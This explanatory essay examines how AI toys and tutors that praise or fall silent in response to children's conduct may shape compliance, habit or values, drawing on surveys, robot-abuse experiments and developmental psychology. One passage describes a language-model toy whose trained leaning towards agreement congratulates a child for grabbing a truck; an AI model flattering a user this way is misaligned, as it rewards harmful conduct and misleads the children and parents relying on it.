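# AI companions and children's moral habits: what a child learns when a toy or tutor rewards and withholds

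## AI toys and tutors that respond to a child's conduct

An AI companion for children is a toy, robot, voice assistant or tutoring program that talks or plays with a child and adapts its responses to what the child does. Some of these machines respond warmly to behavior that adults want to encourage, and go quiet, refuse or stop playing after behavior that adults want to discourage. Parents and teachers do much the same, but it is less clear what a child learns when a machine does it. The child might learn a value, a habit, or only how to keep the machine talking.

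Many parents want AI toys to encourage good behaviour. *AI in the Toy Box* (Robb and Mann, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 1,004 US parents of children up to age eight, conducted for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies young people and technology. Of these parents, 62% said it was very or extremely important for an AI toy to encourage good behaviour or manners. Only helping the child learn ranked higher, at 70%, and companionship ranked last, at 22%. British parents seem uneasy about this role. In the survey behind *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026), published in May by BSI, the UK's national standards body, 70% feared that AI would praise or criticise behaviour without understanding whether it was appropriate or safe.

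### Kinds of companion, and how many children use them

The newest kind is the chatbot toy. Fairplay, a US children's advocacy group, defines AI toys as chatbots inside plush animals, dolls, action figures and children's robots. Three popular ones at the start of 2026 were Grem, a plush alien, Bondu, a stuffed dinosaur, and Miko 3, a small robot. Another product, BubblePal, is a pendant that hangs on any stuffed animal and speaks for it. China had more than 1,500 AI toy companies by 2025, according to Comment's *Smart Connected Toys and the Purpose of Childhood*.

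Hello Barbie, an earlier talking doll from Mattel, used speech recognition to choose among more than 8,000 prerecorded lines (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026, *If My Toy Could Talk*). The current toys run on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting likely continuations of the text it receives, so nobody has recorded or even read the lines in advance. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, write that these toys share open-ended spoken dialogue, memory across interactions and personalised responses. They also watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with three such toys. When the conversation broke down, the children tested and provoked the toys instead of putting them aside. Eight is a small group, but a child who tests a toy this way may work out its rules faster than its makers expect.

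Social robots overlap with chatbot toys, though many have no language model. They interact with people, often in the form of an animal or a toy, and children meet them in schools, autism therapy and hospitals. *Future friends?*, from the European Union's research information service CORDIS, describes CHILDROBOT, a project that studied more than 1,600 children aged eight and nine. The experimenters scripted each robot's behaviour and speech in advance, which suits an experiment but makes the robots rather unlike toys that improvise.

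Voice assistants such as Alexa answer questions and carry out requests around the house. Tutoring programs set exercises and adapt to the learner. Some run on a screen, as on the learning platform Khan Academy, and others are built into toys. Xiao and colleagues mention one such toy, an earlier research system called Maya, which used image and language processing to recognise a child and match activities to the child's pace.

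Estimates of how common AI toys are depend a good deal on what a survey counts. Robb and Mann told parents to leave out general assistants like Alexa and count only toys and devices for children. On that definition, 49% had bought an AI toy or were considering one. Klein (2026), in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, reports that 15% of parents in the same survey had already bought one and another 10% definitely planned to. Ownership was 19% for children aged five to eight and 12% for younger ones. The survey closed on December 8, so ownership was probably higher after Christmas.

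According to Robb and Mann, 23% of children up to eight used a voice assistant every day, 16% an AI learning app and 12% an AI toy, with another 15% using an AI toy weekly. More than a quarter of the children therefore played with an AI toy at least weekly, though only 15% of parents had bought one. Gifts from relatives would explain some of the gap, and some parents probably also interpreted "AI toy" loosely. BSI found that half of UK children up to 16 had an AI toy or learning device, but its examples include tablets, so the figure is best read as an upper limit.

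THE Journal's *Research* (2025) reported that about one in three young children used standalone AI software for learning. Among parents whose children had used AI tools, 55% saw no effect on the child's grasp of school material. In a Pew survey cited in *Dangers posed by AI-powered toys* (Branch, 2025), one in ten parents said that their 5- to 12-year-old used AI chatbots. Use is much higher among older children. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% used AI, nearly a quarter of them daily.

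### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a five-year-old says to a chatbot toy, "I gave Sam the truck." The toy's microphone picks up the sound, and a small program sends it to the next stage only if it classifies the sound as speech. *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (2025) describes this arrangement in MiRo-E, an animal-like robot for use with parents and neurodivergent children.

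A speech-recognition program turns the sound into text. A plain transcript keeps the words but not the wobble in the voice, and it may not show which of two children spoke. It can also be wrong. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes toys that switched on at the wrong moment, missed real attempts to talk and struggled with different speech patterns. At Cambridge, Jenny Gibson and Emily Goodacre led a year of observations of children under five with such toys. The toys could misunderstand the children and respond inappropriately to their emotions, according to CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026).

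The software then assembles the text that the language model will read. For ToyTalk, a system that Xiao and colleagues built, 76 children aged seven to nine each described a favourite toy's job, personality and tone, and wrote rules for how it should behave. ToyTalk puts that description in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any conversation. It also adds instructions for the class, the recent conversation, relevant passages from documents that the teacher uploaded, and the child's latest message.

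The maker of a shop-bought toy writes its standing instructions, which the child never hears. These are the obvious place to make the toy's responses depend on conduct, and one sentence would be enough, such as "When the child describes sharing, praise it warmly." The conversation history can also make responses depend on conduct. If a child said ten minutes ago that she had hit her brother, those words may still be in the text the model reads, and they can affect its later replies. If the toy has memory across sessions, what she said last week can affect them too.

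The model now writes a reply. It generates new wording each time, so the same instruction can produce delighted praise on one occasion and a flat "okay" on the next. A maker who distrusts the model's judgement can add other software to inspect or change the reply before it reaches the child.

Finally, a speech program reads the reply aloud. ToyTalk lets the child choose the voice and its volume, speed and pitch, but a maker could just as easily tie those settings to behaviour, with a bright voice after sharing and a dull one after a tantrum. The software can also play no audio. Ordinary code has to time that silence, because a language model runs only when the software calls it. Movement can depend on conduct as well. MiRo-E's designers drew up a table that matches behaviours of parent and child to a prompt for the model and a set of pre-programmed actions. One prompt has the robot talk briefly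 with the parent, turn to the child, and end by inviting the child to pet it.

### Reinforcement policies and where they come from

A reinforcement policy is the rule that determines how a machine responds to a child's conduct. It has four parts: what the machine detects, what it gives or withholds, for how long, and who set the rule.

ToyTalk had a rule that changed the toys' answers in response to what a child did, although the rule had nothing to do with morals. On one day of the workshop, just before a lesson on AI mistakes, the system could put factual errors into the toys' answers. Each time a child saved a toy's description, a language model scored it on three dimensions. A low score on any of them triggered the errors, so a toy might say that a caterpillar ate five apples when the original reply said three. The errors stopped once the child saved a revised description with no low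 scores. The researchers wrote the rule, and instructors could turn it on or off.

Reinforcement, strictly, is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent, whatever the designer intended, so a maker can give a toy a rule for responding to children without reinforcing anything they do. In the workshop, children whose toy did not behave as they expected mostly corrected it, persisted or tested it again, and few went back to the settings.

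A toy may also withhold interaction after a child is affectionate. The Guardian's *AI toys for young children must be more tightly regulated, say researchers* (2026) describes Charlotte, aged five, chatting happily to a soft toy called Gabbo at a London play centre. She talked about her family and offered it kisses, but when she said, "Gabbo, I love you", the conversation stopped abruptly. It is very unlikely that anyone at the company wanted to discourage affection, but to Charlotte, a warm remark was followed by withheld interaction (any pause, silence, refusal or hiding by a machine that depends on what the child did). If that happened every time, she might well stop saying it.

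So it matters where a policy comes from, and there are three quite different origins.

A programmer can hand-code the rule for how a device responds to a child's conduct. Some voice assistants have a setting that rewards a "please", and one tortoise-shaped robot withdraws into its shell when a child hits it. These rules are crude, but they give the same response to the same input every time, and anyone with access to the code can read them.

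A maker can instead write an instruction for a language model in ordinary sentences, which takes very little skill. In *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, da Costa reports that researchers at the consumer group PIRG built teddy-bear chatbots in 15 minutes. Seven-year-olds can do it too. Of 71 children whose ToyTalk designs Xiao and colleagues analysed, 41 asked for civility, such as no bad words and no bullying, and 27 said that the toy must not hurt people. These rules were about the toy's manners, but the children could have written rules about a child's manners in the same way. However, the model has to interpret the instruction. "Praise sharing" doesn't specify whether it counts as sharing when a child gives up the truck because an adult is glaring at her, and the model may decide this differently from one day to the next.

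Sometimes nobody writes a rule for what to reward, and the policy is a tendency that training left in the model. Xiao and colleagues warn that a model may add traits to a character that no one specified. One such trait is likely to be approval. The paediatric surgeon Dana Suskind worries about machines that are endlessly patient and, in the words of Michigan Public's *'The Trojan Teddy Bear'* (2026), "relentlessly affirming". If a child reports with pride that she got the truck off Sam, a model that leans towards agreement may congratulate her, and so reward grabbing although no one programmed or instructed it to. There is no good answer to who set this rule, because one company chose the model and another trained it, possibly without either considering such a case.

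Most products will combine written instructions, coded rules and the model's own habits. A written instruction can call for a silence and a coded timer can enforce it, while the model's habits determine how gushing the praise is the rest of the time. A parent who reads the box will learn, at best, about the written instruction.

### A bear that praises sharing

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a talking bear for five-year-olds. When the child shares, the bear says something warm about it and suggests a game. When the child grabs, the bear falls silent for two minutes, whatever the child says, and then carries on as before. The designers wrote this rule, and the child's parents bought the bear partly because of it.

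Detection is the weak part. Grabbing makes no sound of its own. A bear with only a microphone would have to infer it from a wail, or from "Mine!" or "She took it!" The rule that the child actually lives with may then be closer to "the bear goes quiet when somebody protests." A silent theft costs nothing under that rule, and a child who shouts while defending her own truck loses her playmate. A camera would help, as would a button on a parent's phone. But suppose the company has done its work well, and the bear gets it right nearly every time. After a few weeks the child grabs less and shares more. She could have drawn any of several lessons:

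- Share. Other children want a turn too, and giving them one is the right thing to do.
- Share when the bear is listening. Elsewhere, sharing earns nothing and grabbing costs nothing.
- Please whoever controls the fun. Sharing is merely what this bear happens to reward, and if the next toy rewards telling tales on a brother, then she should do that.
- Affection must be earned. Friends are warm to children who behave well and go silent on those who do not, and perhaps she should treat her own friends that way.

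She may also have drawn two of these conclusions at once. Or she may never have connected the silence with the grabbing, and may think the bear gets tired.

A parent who sees a child hand over a toy truck, and hears her AI bear tell her how kind that was, would struggle to tell why she shared it. Differences in motive show up later, when the bear is put away or a replacement toy rewards something else.

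## How reward and interrupted play change behaviour

The bear's rule can make a child share more often, whatever she believes about sharing. Psychologists call this operant conditioning, in which the consequence of an act makes a person or animal do it more or less often in future. The concept leaves out motives, which is a limitation, but it helps predict what a toy's rule will do, including some results its designers would not want.

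### The operant terms, applied to the bear

Positive reinforcement makes a behaviour more frequent by adding something straight after it. *Therapists’ Expressions of Agreement in Therapeutic Conversations With Chinese Children With ASD* sorts these reinforcers into food, sensations, objects such as stickers, activities, and social reinforcers such as praise, attention and physical contact. The bear offers praise, which is a social reinforcer, and a game, which is an activity.

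The bear's responses reinforce a behaviour if they lead the child to do it more often. Suppose a child shared four times a day before the bear arrived and nine times a day a month later. If nothing else in the house changed, the bear reinforced sharing. If she still shares four times a day, it didn't, however warm it sounded. The same test applies to consequences that adults intend as unpleasant. In one preschool, researchers showed that teachers' attention was helping to maintain a child's aggression towards his peers. A bear that responds to grabbing with a long, interesting talk could have the same effect.

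Punishment by removal makes a behaviour less frequent by taking away something pleasant after the behaviour occurs. The bear's designers intend the two-minute silence to work this way. If the child still grabs as often as before, perhaps because she was already tired of the bear, the silence has not punished grabbing.

The bear's silence differs from extinction, in which a behaviour declines because its own reward stops coming. The reward for grabbing is mainly the truck, which the child keeps when the bear goes silent. The silence therefore adds a penalty but doesn't extinguish grabbing. To do that, an adult would have to make sure that grabbing no longer got the child the truck. Sharing, however, could easily undergo extinction if the bear's praise was the main thing maintaining it and the battery ran out.

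When a reward stops, the behaviour it encouraged sometimes becomes more frequent or intense before it declines, which psychologists call an extinction burst. A child whose bear has stopped praising her may hand Sam the truck five times in ten minutes, looking at the bear each time. If shouting used to make the bear talk, she may shout louder when it stops working. If the bear then answers, it has rewarded the louder shouting. A company that changed a toy's rule and measured only the first hour could wrongly conclude that the change had backfired.

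A schedule of reinforcement determines which responses earn the reward. On a continuous schedule, the bear praises every share. On an intermittent one, it praises only some, perhaps every third share or a third of them at random. Children usually learn faster on a continuous schedule, but behaviour tends to last longer after the reward stops if the reward was intermittent, because the child is used to some attempts going unrewarded. A bear that runs on a language model will probably follow an intermittent schedule without anyone choosing it, because it will miss some shares and its replies vary. That might make sharing more persistent. But the same unreliability is a defect when the bear is meant to go silent after a grab, because a child who gets away with half her grabs has good reason to try again.

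*Social Coordination Maintained by Progressive Delay of Coordination-Dependent Reinforcement* reports evidence that a delay between coordinated behaviour and its reward may disrupt the behaviour, and that a signal during the delay may reduce the disruption. The paper's suggestions about children's cooperative play are extrapolated from that experiment. Still, a chatbot toy often takes a second or two to answer, and a chime at the moment a child shares might help the child connect the later praise with sharing.

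A behaviour is under stimulus control when it is much more likely if a particular cue is present, usually because the cue has accompanied reward in the past. A child who shares when the bear's light is on but grabs when the bear is in the cupboard shows stimulus control by the bear. People can also be cues. In a 1969 experiment with children with intellectual disabilities, one adult rewarded the children only when they played together, while another gave rewards regardless of what they did. The children played together when the first adult came in, but the second adult's arrival made no difference. When the adults swapped roles, the children's behaviour switched too, so they were responding to how each adult gave rewards and not to anything else about the person.

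A behaviour generalises when it spreads to cues, places or forms that the training did not include. The child's sharing has generalised if she starts to share at nursery, where there is no bear, or shares crayons after praise for sharing trucks. The designers need her sharing to generalise, but a reward does not guarantee this.

### Why children hit robots

Most experiments in which a robot withholds play from children concern mistreatment of the robot itself, a simpler behaviour than grabbing. Researchers call this robot abuse, which includes hitting the robot, insulting it and blocking its path. Children's reasons for mistreating the robot determine which of its reactions will work as rewards.

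IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes two studies from a shopping complex in Osaka, where researchers remotely operated a robot called Robovie 2. When somebody blocked its way, the robot politely asked the person to move, and if that failed, it went in the opposite direction. Unsupervised groups of children blocked it on purpose. Some kicked and hit it, and one child called it an idiot eight times. The researchers interviewed 23 of the worst-behaved children, aged five to nine. About three quarters described the robot as human-like, and half believed their behaviour was stressful or painful for it. Most had done it because they were curious about the robot's reactions or enjoyed it.

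So thinking that the robot could suffer did not stop many of these children. And if a child hits a robot to see what it will do, almost any reaction may be a reward. *Too good to be true* (2024) describes a public experiment in which a small humanoid robot offered people free gifts. Nine people touched the robot uninvited, and eight of them pressed its power button repeatedly. When touched, the robot said "Do not touch me." Two people walked away when they heard this, but most of the others were amused and touched it more, until the experimenters stepped in. The experimenters did not record ages, so these people may well have been adults.

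A stronger reaction sometimes works better. Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, had 23 Japanese second and third graders meet a patrolling robot four times. An assistant encouraged the children to get in its way, then left them to do so. On one visit the robot only asked the child to move. On the others it acted furious (loud, fast speech and a swinging arm), acted quietly angry, or scolded the child, in an order that varied between children. With the furious robot, the average number of obstructions fell from 4.65 to 2.91. Quiet anger and scolding had no reliable effect, although the children recognised both as anger.

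Even the furious robot did not reliably reduce the total time that children spent in its way. Nishiwaki and colleagues suggest that a few children stayed for a very long time whatever the robot did. The rule that set the robot's anger may also have contributed. Anger was a number from 0 to 100 that rose by 2 for every second of obstruction and fell by 0.5 for every second without it. Mild anger began at 65 and strong anger at 95, so a child who started from zero had to stand in the way for about 33 seconds to see mild anger and about 48 seconds to see the full display. Thirteen of the children said that they were curious about the robot's behaviour or amused by it. The rule rewarded persistence in children like the one who explained, "It was scary, but I wanted to hear what the robot would say."

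The children also found a gap in the rule. The software counted only standing in front of the robot as obstruction, and many children began walking close behind or beside it, which produced no reaction. One child said that a person would have minded. The bear similarly misses silent thefts.

Other children seem to make a large difference to whether a child abuses a robot. Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023), in *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, first traced how nine children went from approaching a robot to mild, physical and then severe abuse. They then coded the behaviour of 522 children who visited the area, and of 363 who had physically abused the robot. At each stage, whether a child went further was related to what other children were doing. Children were more likely to hit the robot when another child was hitting it, and more likely to escalate when others joined in or encouraged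 them. These are correlations, and some may arise only because rowdy children arrive together.

To prevent abuse, the Osaka researchers had the robot escape. It estimated the risk from how long an interaction had lasted, how crowded the place was and how tall the people nearby were, and when the risk was high it headed for a crowd or for somebody taller than 1.4 metres. Jason Choi of the South Korean company Naver Labs has said that robots which flee only excite children's curiosity, but Nishiwaki and colleagues, two of whom worked on the escaping robot, report that escaping did reduce abuse. Both could be right, because this robot ran towards adults, and the adults may have stopped the children.

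### The tortoise that hides

Choi and his colleagues built Shelly, a tortoise-shaped robot that withdraws into its shell when a child hits it. *Designing Shelly, a Robot Capable of Assessing and Restraining Children's Robot Abusing Behaviors* (Ku, Choi and colleagues, 2018) reports that when the robot hid for an appropriate time, abuse fell and children stayed engaged. The team's companion paper, *Shelly, a Tortoise-Like Robot for One-to-Many Interaction with Children* (2018), describes two prototypes and field tests with groups of children. Both papers are only two pages long, but IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn That Robot Abuse Is a Bad Thing* adds a good deal of detail and an interview with Choi.

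Shelly is large enough for five to seven children to play with at once. Vibration sensors in its shell detect touches and impacts, and the robot responds with coloured lights, its head and four wiggling limbs. When a child hits, kicks or lifts it, Shelly switches off the lights, pulls in its head and limbs, and stops interacting for a fixed time. This reinforcement policy is much cleaner than the bear's because the sensors detect the blow itself.

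The team compared a version of Shelly that never hid with versions that hid for different lengths of time. Hiding for 14 seconds significantly reduced abusive behaviour. Hiding for 7 seconds increased it, because the children treated the hiding as a reward. When Shelly hid for 28 seconds, the children got bored and left.

Before the children played, the experimenters told them that Shelly would get scared and hide for a little while if they abused it, so the experiment doesn't show that children would work out the rule by themselves. The word "scared" may also have made some of them hold back out of sympathy. But the warning is unlikely to explain the whole effect. If the children who met the 7-second version heard the same warning, sympathy should have reduced their hitting too, but it went up.

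Some of the restraint came from the other children. When one child's hitting stopped the game, those who wanted to keep playing complained, and if the child carried on, they eventually put a stop to it. The team ran several tests in the same place, so some children had already met Shelly, and these children told newcomers to pet the robot and not hit it. This weakens the comparison between hiding times, since part of a later group may already have known how to behave. Because other children influenced behaviour, the 14-second result may not hold for a child alone in a bedroom with a toy bear. According to Choi, most two- to four-year-olds hit the robot without understanding that they shouldn't, until their parents told them.

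The team hoped that Shelly would teach children not to abuse other robots. Choi told IEEE Spectrum that they had not specifically verified this, although he believed the children had learned it. I would conclude from the tests only that children hit Shelly less when it hid in response.

### Why 7, 14 and 28 seconds gave three results

A calculation with invented numbers shows how one rule can have such different effects. Suppose a child gains 10 units from watching Shelly hide, loses 1 unit for each second of lost play, and leaves if she would lose more than 20 units in one wait. If Shelly hides for *t* seconds, a hit is worth 10 − *t* units to the child.

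| Hiding time | Value of the display | Cost of the full wait | Net value of a hit | What the child does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 seconds | 10 | 7 | +3 | Hits more, because hitting pays |
| 14 seconds | 10 | 14 | −4 | Hits less and stays |
| 28 seconds | 10 | 28 | −18 | Leaves before the robot comes out |

With these numbers, a hiding time of more than 10 seconds and up to 20 discourages hitting and keeps the child there. At 28 seconds the hitting also stops, but only because the child has left. An engineer who counted only hits might choose 28 seconds as the best setting.

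The range of hiding times that works depends on the child and on how good the game is. If she enjoys playing with Shelly only half as much, each second of waiting loses her 0.5 units, so a 14-second wait loses her 7 and a hit is again worth +3. A duller robot therefore has to hide for longer. For some children no hiding time works. If the display is worth 16 units to a child who leaves when the loss from waiting exceeds 12, hitting still leaves her better off after any wait she would sit through. The display probably also becomes less appealing with repetition. Once it is worth only 4 units, a 7-second wait gives −3, so a rule that encouraged hitting in the first week would discourage it in the third.

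The bear's silence has a different problem. It is not very entertaining, but a child who has just grabbed a truck still has the truck. Suppose the truck is worth 30 units to her. At the same rate of one unit per second, a two-minute silence could take away up to 120 units. But if she wanders off after 20 seconds and finds something else to do, she loses only 20 and ends up 10 ahead. A longer silence would not change this, because she is no longer waiting for it to end.

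### Experiments that rewarded sharing and cooperation

In *Effect of Contingent and Non-Contingent Social Reinforcement on the Cooperative Play*, Hart, Reynolds and colleagues (1968) studied one five-year-old girl. In one condition, adults gave her friendly attention at random through the school day. In the other, they gave it when she played cooperatively. Her cooperative play changed significantly only in the second condition, so a toy that gives a child friendly attention whatever she does should not be expected to make her more cooperative.

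One girl is a small sample, but an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had a similar result. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Allen recounts how nursery-school teachers changed the way a four-year-old dealt with other children by carefully timing their attention, while observers recorded the child's behaviour every ten seconds. The researchers checked at random points through the rest of the school year and found that the change had lasted. This is likely because other children are fun to play with, so once the child was among them, their company could replace the teachers' attention. Sharing may work like this too. That is the most hopeful route for the bear, but it depends on Sam starting to offer his own toys in return.

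Sharing is a harder test when the child has to give something up. In *The Effects of Instructional Prompts and Praise on Children's Donation Rates*, Gelfand and colleagues (1975) let kindergarten and first-grade children earn pennies in a game and donate some to help another child. Prompts and praise from an adult increased the donations. In *The Effects of Positive Reinforcement, Attributions, and Punishment on Model Induced Altruism in Children*, Rushton and Teachman (1978) had boys watch an adult give away some of his winnings, then praised or criticised the boys when they did the same. Praise raised their giving and criticism lowered it, and the difference was still there two weeks later. A reaction to the adult's last remark would not have lasted that long, but the boys were back in much the same situation, so the result is only weak evidence about giving elsewhere.

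Reward cannot fully explain why children start sharing. Most infants show and offer things to other people by their first birthday, and *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* reports that social reinforcement does not significantly influence this early sharing. Children do have to learn from experience when, where and what to share. By the age of five, then, a bear is adjusting something the child already does. Rewards can also weaken a willingness the child already had, a risk these experiments were not designed to detect.

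In *Correspondence Between Saying and Doing*, Rogers-Warren and Baer (1976) rewarded preschool children for reporting that they had shared or had praised another child. Rewarding only true reports increased actual sharing much more than rewarding all reports, true or not. A toy bear that can hear but not see can mostly reward only what children report. It gives the same praise for "I gave Sam the truck" whether or not Sam has the truck, so the easiest thing for the child to learn is to say it.

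The other experiment, from 1979, is more encouraging for a machine that talks. Researchers taught some children to share by handing things over and others to share in what they said to each other. Children who learned only to hand things over shared more at first, but the increase did not last or spread to a setting where they had not been trained. Children who learned to share in words also began to hand things over, and some of the gains lasted and spread to the new setting. Teaching both worked only slightly better than teaching the words alone. A bear that helps a child to ask "Do you want a turn?" may therefore achieve more than one that counts how often children hand over the truck.

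## Compliance, habit and value

The experiments on sharing mostly measured how often children shared, not why they did. A child who shares more may be complying, may have formed a habit or may have come to value sharing.

Compliance means doing what somebody asks because of the consequence, or because that person is there. It isn't wrong in itself; a toddler who stops at the kerb because her father shouted is complying. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* explains the earliest compliance by ordinary reinforcement. Young children learn that giving brings hugs just as they learn that reaching brings toys, and they can learn this by watching another child give a toy and get a hug. They don't need to understand giving as something people ought to do.

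A moral habit is a settled tendency to act in a morally relevant way without deciding each time. A familiar cue usually triggers the habit, which continues for a while after its reward has lost its appeal. A child is acting from habit if she hands over the truck whenever Sam holds out his hand, even in a week when the bear bores her.

A value is a standard the child holds as her own. She follows it even when no one is watching or rewarding her, applies it to new cases and can give reasons for it. Internalisation is the process by which a demand from outside becomes a value.

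Value, habit and compliance can all influence the same act. An honest adult may pay her taxes out of principle, routine and, in part, fear of a fine. To find out which matters most, somebody has to remove the others.

### Four tests for a value

The definition of a value suggests four tests, each harder to run than it sounds. They are whether the child acts on the value when nobody is watching, acts on it without a reward, applies it to a new case, and can give a reason for it that refers to the people affected.

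The first test depends on the child believing that she is alone. A girl whose bear has a microphone may think it can still hear her from the cupboard. Even in a well-run test, a single result is weak evidence about a child. UC San Diego's *Lied-to Children More Likely to Cheat and Lie* describes an experiment in which an adult asked children not to peek at a mystery toy, then left them alone with it for 90 seconds while cameras recorded them. Among children aged five to seven to whom the experimenter had not lied, about 60% peeked, and about 60% of the peekers lied about it. Among those to whom the experimenter had lied beforehand, nearly 80% peeked and nearly 90% of the peekers lied, so the test partly measures how the adult has behaved.

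The second test has a similar difficulty. A parent can switch off the bear's praise but not Sam's smile, and a child who still shares may just have found that sharing makes games with Sam more fun. The third test needs a situation clearly different from the ones the bear praised. A child who shares crayons after being praised for sharing trucks could be generalising from one toy to another. Moving over on a bench for a child with nowhere to sit would be stronger evidence, because it looks nothing like the behaviour the bear rewarded.

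The fourth test depends on language. A five-year-old may care that Sam is waiting but be unable to say so. She may also repeat "It makes Sam happy" because the bear says it every day. Asking her about a situation the bear has never mentioned is better.

Suppose the same bear, with the same rule, produced four different versions of the child. Ada shares only when the bear can hear her. Ruth shares toy trucks at home even when the bear is switched off, but she doesn't take turns on the swings. Nina shares everywhere and feels dreadful when she doesn't, because "bad girls don't share." Tess usually shares, and when a new boy arrives at nursery she gives him her place at the water table.

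| Child | Unobserved | Unrewarded | New case | Her reason | Best description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | No | No | Only if the bear is listening | "Then Bear plays with me" | Compliance |
| Ruth | Yes, with trucks at home | Yes, at least for some weeks | No | "That's what we do" | Habit |
| Nina | Yes | Yes | Yes | "I'd be a bad girl" | A rule she obeys but doesn't understand |
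| Tess | Usually | Usually | Yes | "He hadn't had a go" | Value |

All four children share while the bear is listening. Ada would look like a success in any test the company ran with the bear in the room. Nina is the hardest to classify because she passes every test of conduct and fails only on her reason for sharing. Tess will still grab sometimes, just as adults with sincere values sometimes lapse, so a single grab should not count heavily against her.

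### Reasoning and empathy

Psychologists disagree about how a child gets from Ada's position to Tess's. Jean Piaget, in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), emphasised reasoning. He argued that young children treat rules as fixed commands from adults and judge an act largely by the damage it does. He asked them to compare a boy who broke fifteen cups by accident with a boy who broke one while trying to steal jam, and younger children often thought the first boy naughtier. He believed that children come to understand rules as agreements for everybody's benefit mainly by arguing and cooperating with other children, because adults have too much authority to teach this well.

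If Piaget was right, a five-year-old will treat the bear's rule as one more command. She might learn fairness from quarrelling with Sam over whose turn it is with the truck, because Sam wants it too and can refuse to play. The bear doesn't want the truck, so she and the bear have nothing to bargain over.

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended Piaget's work. He gave people dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, then scored their reasons, whichever answer they chose, and arranged those reasons in six stages. People at the first stage want to avoid punishment, at the second they look for a fair exchange that benefits them, and at the third they want others to think well of them. At later stages they appeal to law, then to social agreements and universal principles. The bear's silence gives a child a first-stage reason to share, its game a second-stage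 reason, and its praise a third-stage one. None of these would move her up a stage. Kohlberg thought that required discussion and exposure to reasoning somewhat better than her own.

Young children often behave better than they reason, which is a problem for both accounts. Preschoolers comfort other children, and they distinguish moral rules from mere conventions earlier than Piaget or Kohlberg thought. An interview may largely measure how well a child can explain herself. Kohlberg's defenders can answer that people need reasoning to deal with unfamiliar cases, and that reasoning is related to conduct. Augusto Blasi found a link between the two in most of the studies he reviewed in 1980, though it was far from perfect. A five-year-old's poor explanation of why she shares is weak evidence that she doesn't value sharing.

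Martin Hoffman, another American psychologist, gave empathy the central role. He divided discipline into power assertion (force, threats and the removal of privileges), love withdrawal (showing anger or disappointment by turning away) and induction (explaining how an act affects other people). A parent who says "Sam is crying because he was still playing with that" is using induction.

In Hoffman's account of induction, the explanation directs the child's attention to Sam's distress, and she feels some of it herself. She also learns from the explanation that she caused the distress, which turns her sympathy into guilt. After many such episodes she remembers the link between grabbing, another child's distress and her own guilt, but forgets who first pointed it out, so the thought comes to feel like her own. The pressure on her has to be moderate, because she may not listen if there is none,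 and too much makes her worry about what will happen to her and stop thinking about Sam.

When the bear goes silent, the child feels the loss but learns nothing about Sam, so she will probably think about the bear instead. On Hoffman's account, the company would do better to have the bear say what happened to Sam and suggest how she could put it right.

Much of the evidence for induction is correlational, and the cause could run the other way. Parents find it easier to reason with a calm child who listens, and such a child might have turned out considerate under almost any discipline. Experiments that assign explanations at random avoid this problem. In a 1983 experiment of this kind with nine- and ten-year-olds, Leon Kuczynski found that a reason that referred to someone else's interests was more effective than a bare prohibition. The children in his study were about twice the age of the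 bear's owner.

Observations at home suggest that harm to others matters somewhat to children much earlier. *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* reports that infants complied at once in 59% of situations where the mother forbade harming somebody, compared with 42% of those about the infant's own safety and 46% of those about practical matters. The difference remained when the researchers excluded situations in which the mother physically intervened. The infants may have been showing early concern for others, or their mothers may have sounded more serious when forbidding harm.

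### Willing and unwilling compliance

Ada's compliance is only one kind. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), distinguishes willing compliance, where children do what a parent asks because they want to, from coerced compliance, where they do it to avoid punishment or gain a reward. It adds that a child's motive can be hard to judge.

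The developmental psychologist Grazyna Kochanska distinguished two kinds of compliance in toddlers. In her studies, mothers asked their children to tidy up toys, or not to touch some attractive toys on a shelf. A child showed situational compliance if she cooperated but needed constant prompting and drifted away without it. A child showed committed compliance if she took up the task eagerly and carried on without reminders. Children who showed more committed compliance were also more likely to follow their mother's rules when alone, which was generally not true of situational compliance. Kochanska thought that children become eager to cooperate with a parent who is responsive to them.

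The bear constantly prompts the child with praise and silence, so it should produce mostly situational compliance. A child who loves her bear might comply more eagerly, but she would be doing it to please the bear, and she might not be as eager with a babysitter.

Kochanska measured toddlers' temperament and found that it changed which kind of parenting mattered. Gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience among fearful toddlers but made little difference among fearless ones, for whom a close relationship with the mother was the better predictor. An attentive temperament may help a toddler both tidy up happily and resist temptation when alone, but if temperament alone explained the results, parenting should not have mattered in either group. Her studies were not experiments, but they suggest that one setting for the bear's silence is unlikely to suit every child.

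Grusec and Goodnow (1994), in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, divided internalisation into two steps. The child must perceive the parent's message accurately and then accept it. Clear, consistent messages at her level of understanding help her perceive it accurately. Acceptance depends on whether she finds the discipline fair and fitting, wants to agree with the parent, and feels that the conclusion is partly her own.

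This is probably the most useful account for working out what has gone wrong with a toy. If the child doesn't know why the bear has gone silent, the company can have the bear explain. But she may understand the rule and think it unfair, because Sam grabbed the truck from her first and the bear didn't detect it. A clearer explanation would then only make her angrier. The company would need a better rule, or an adult who could hear her side.

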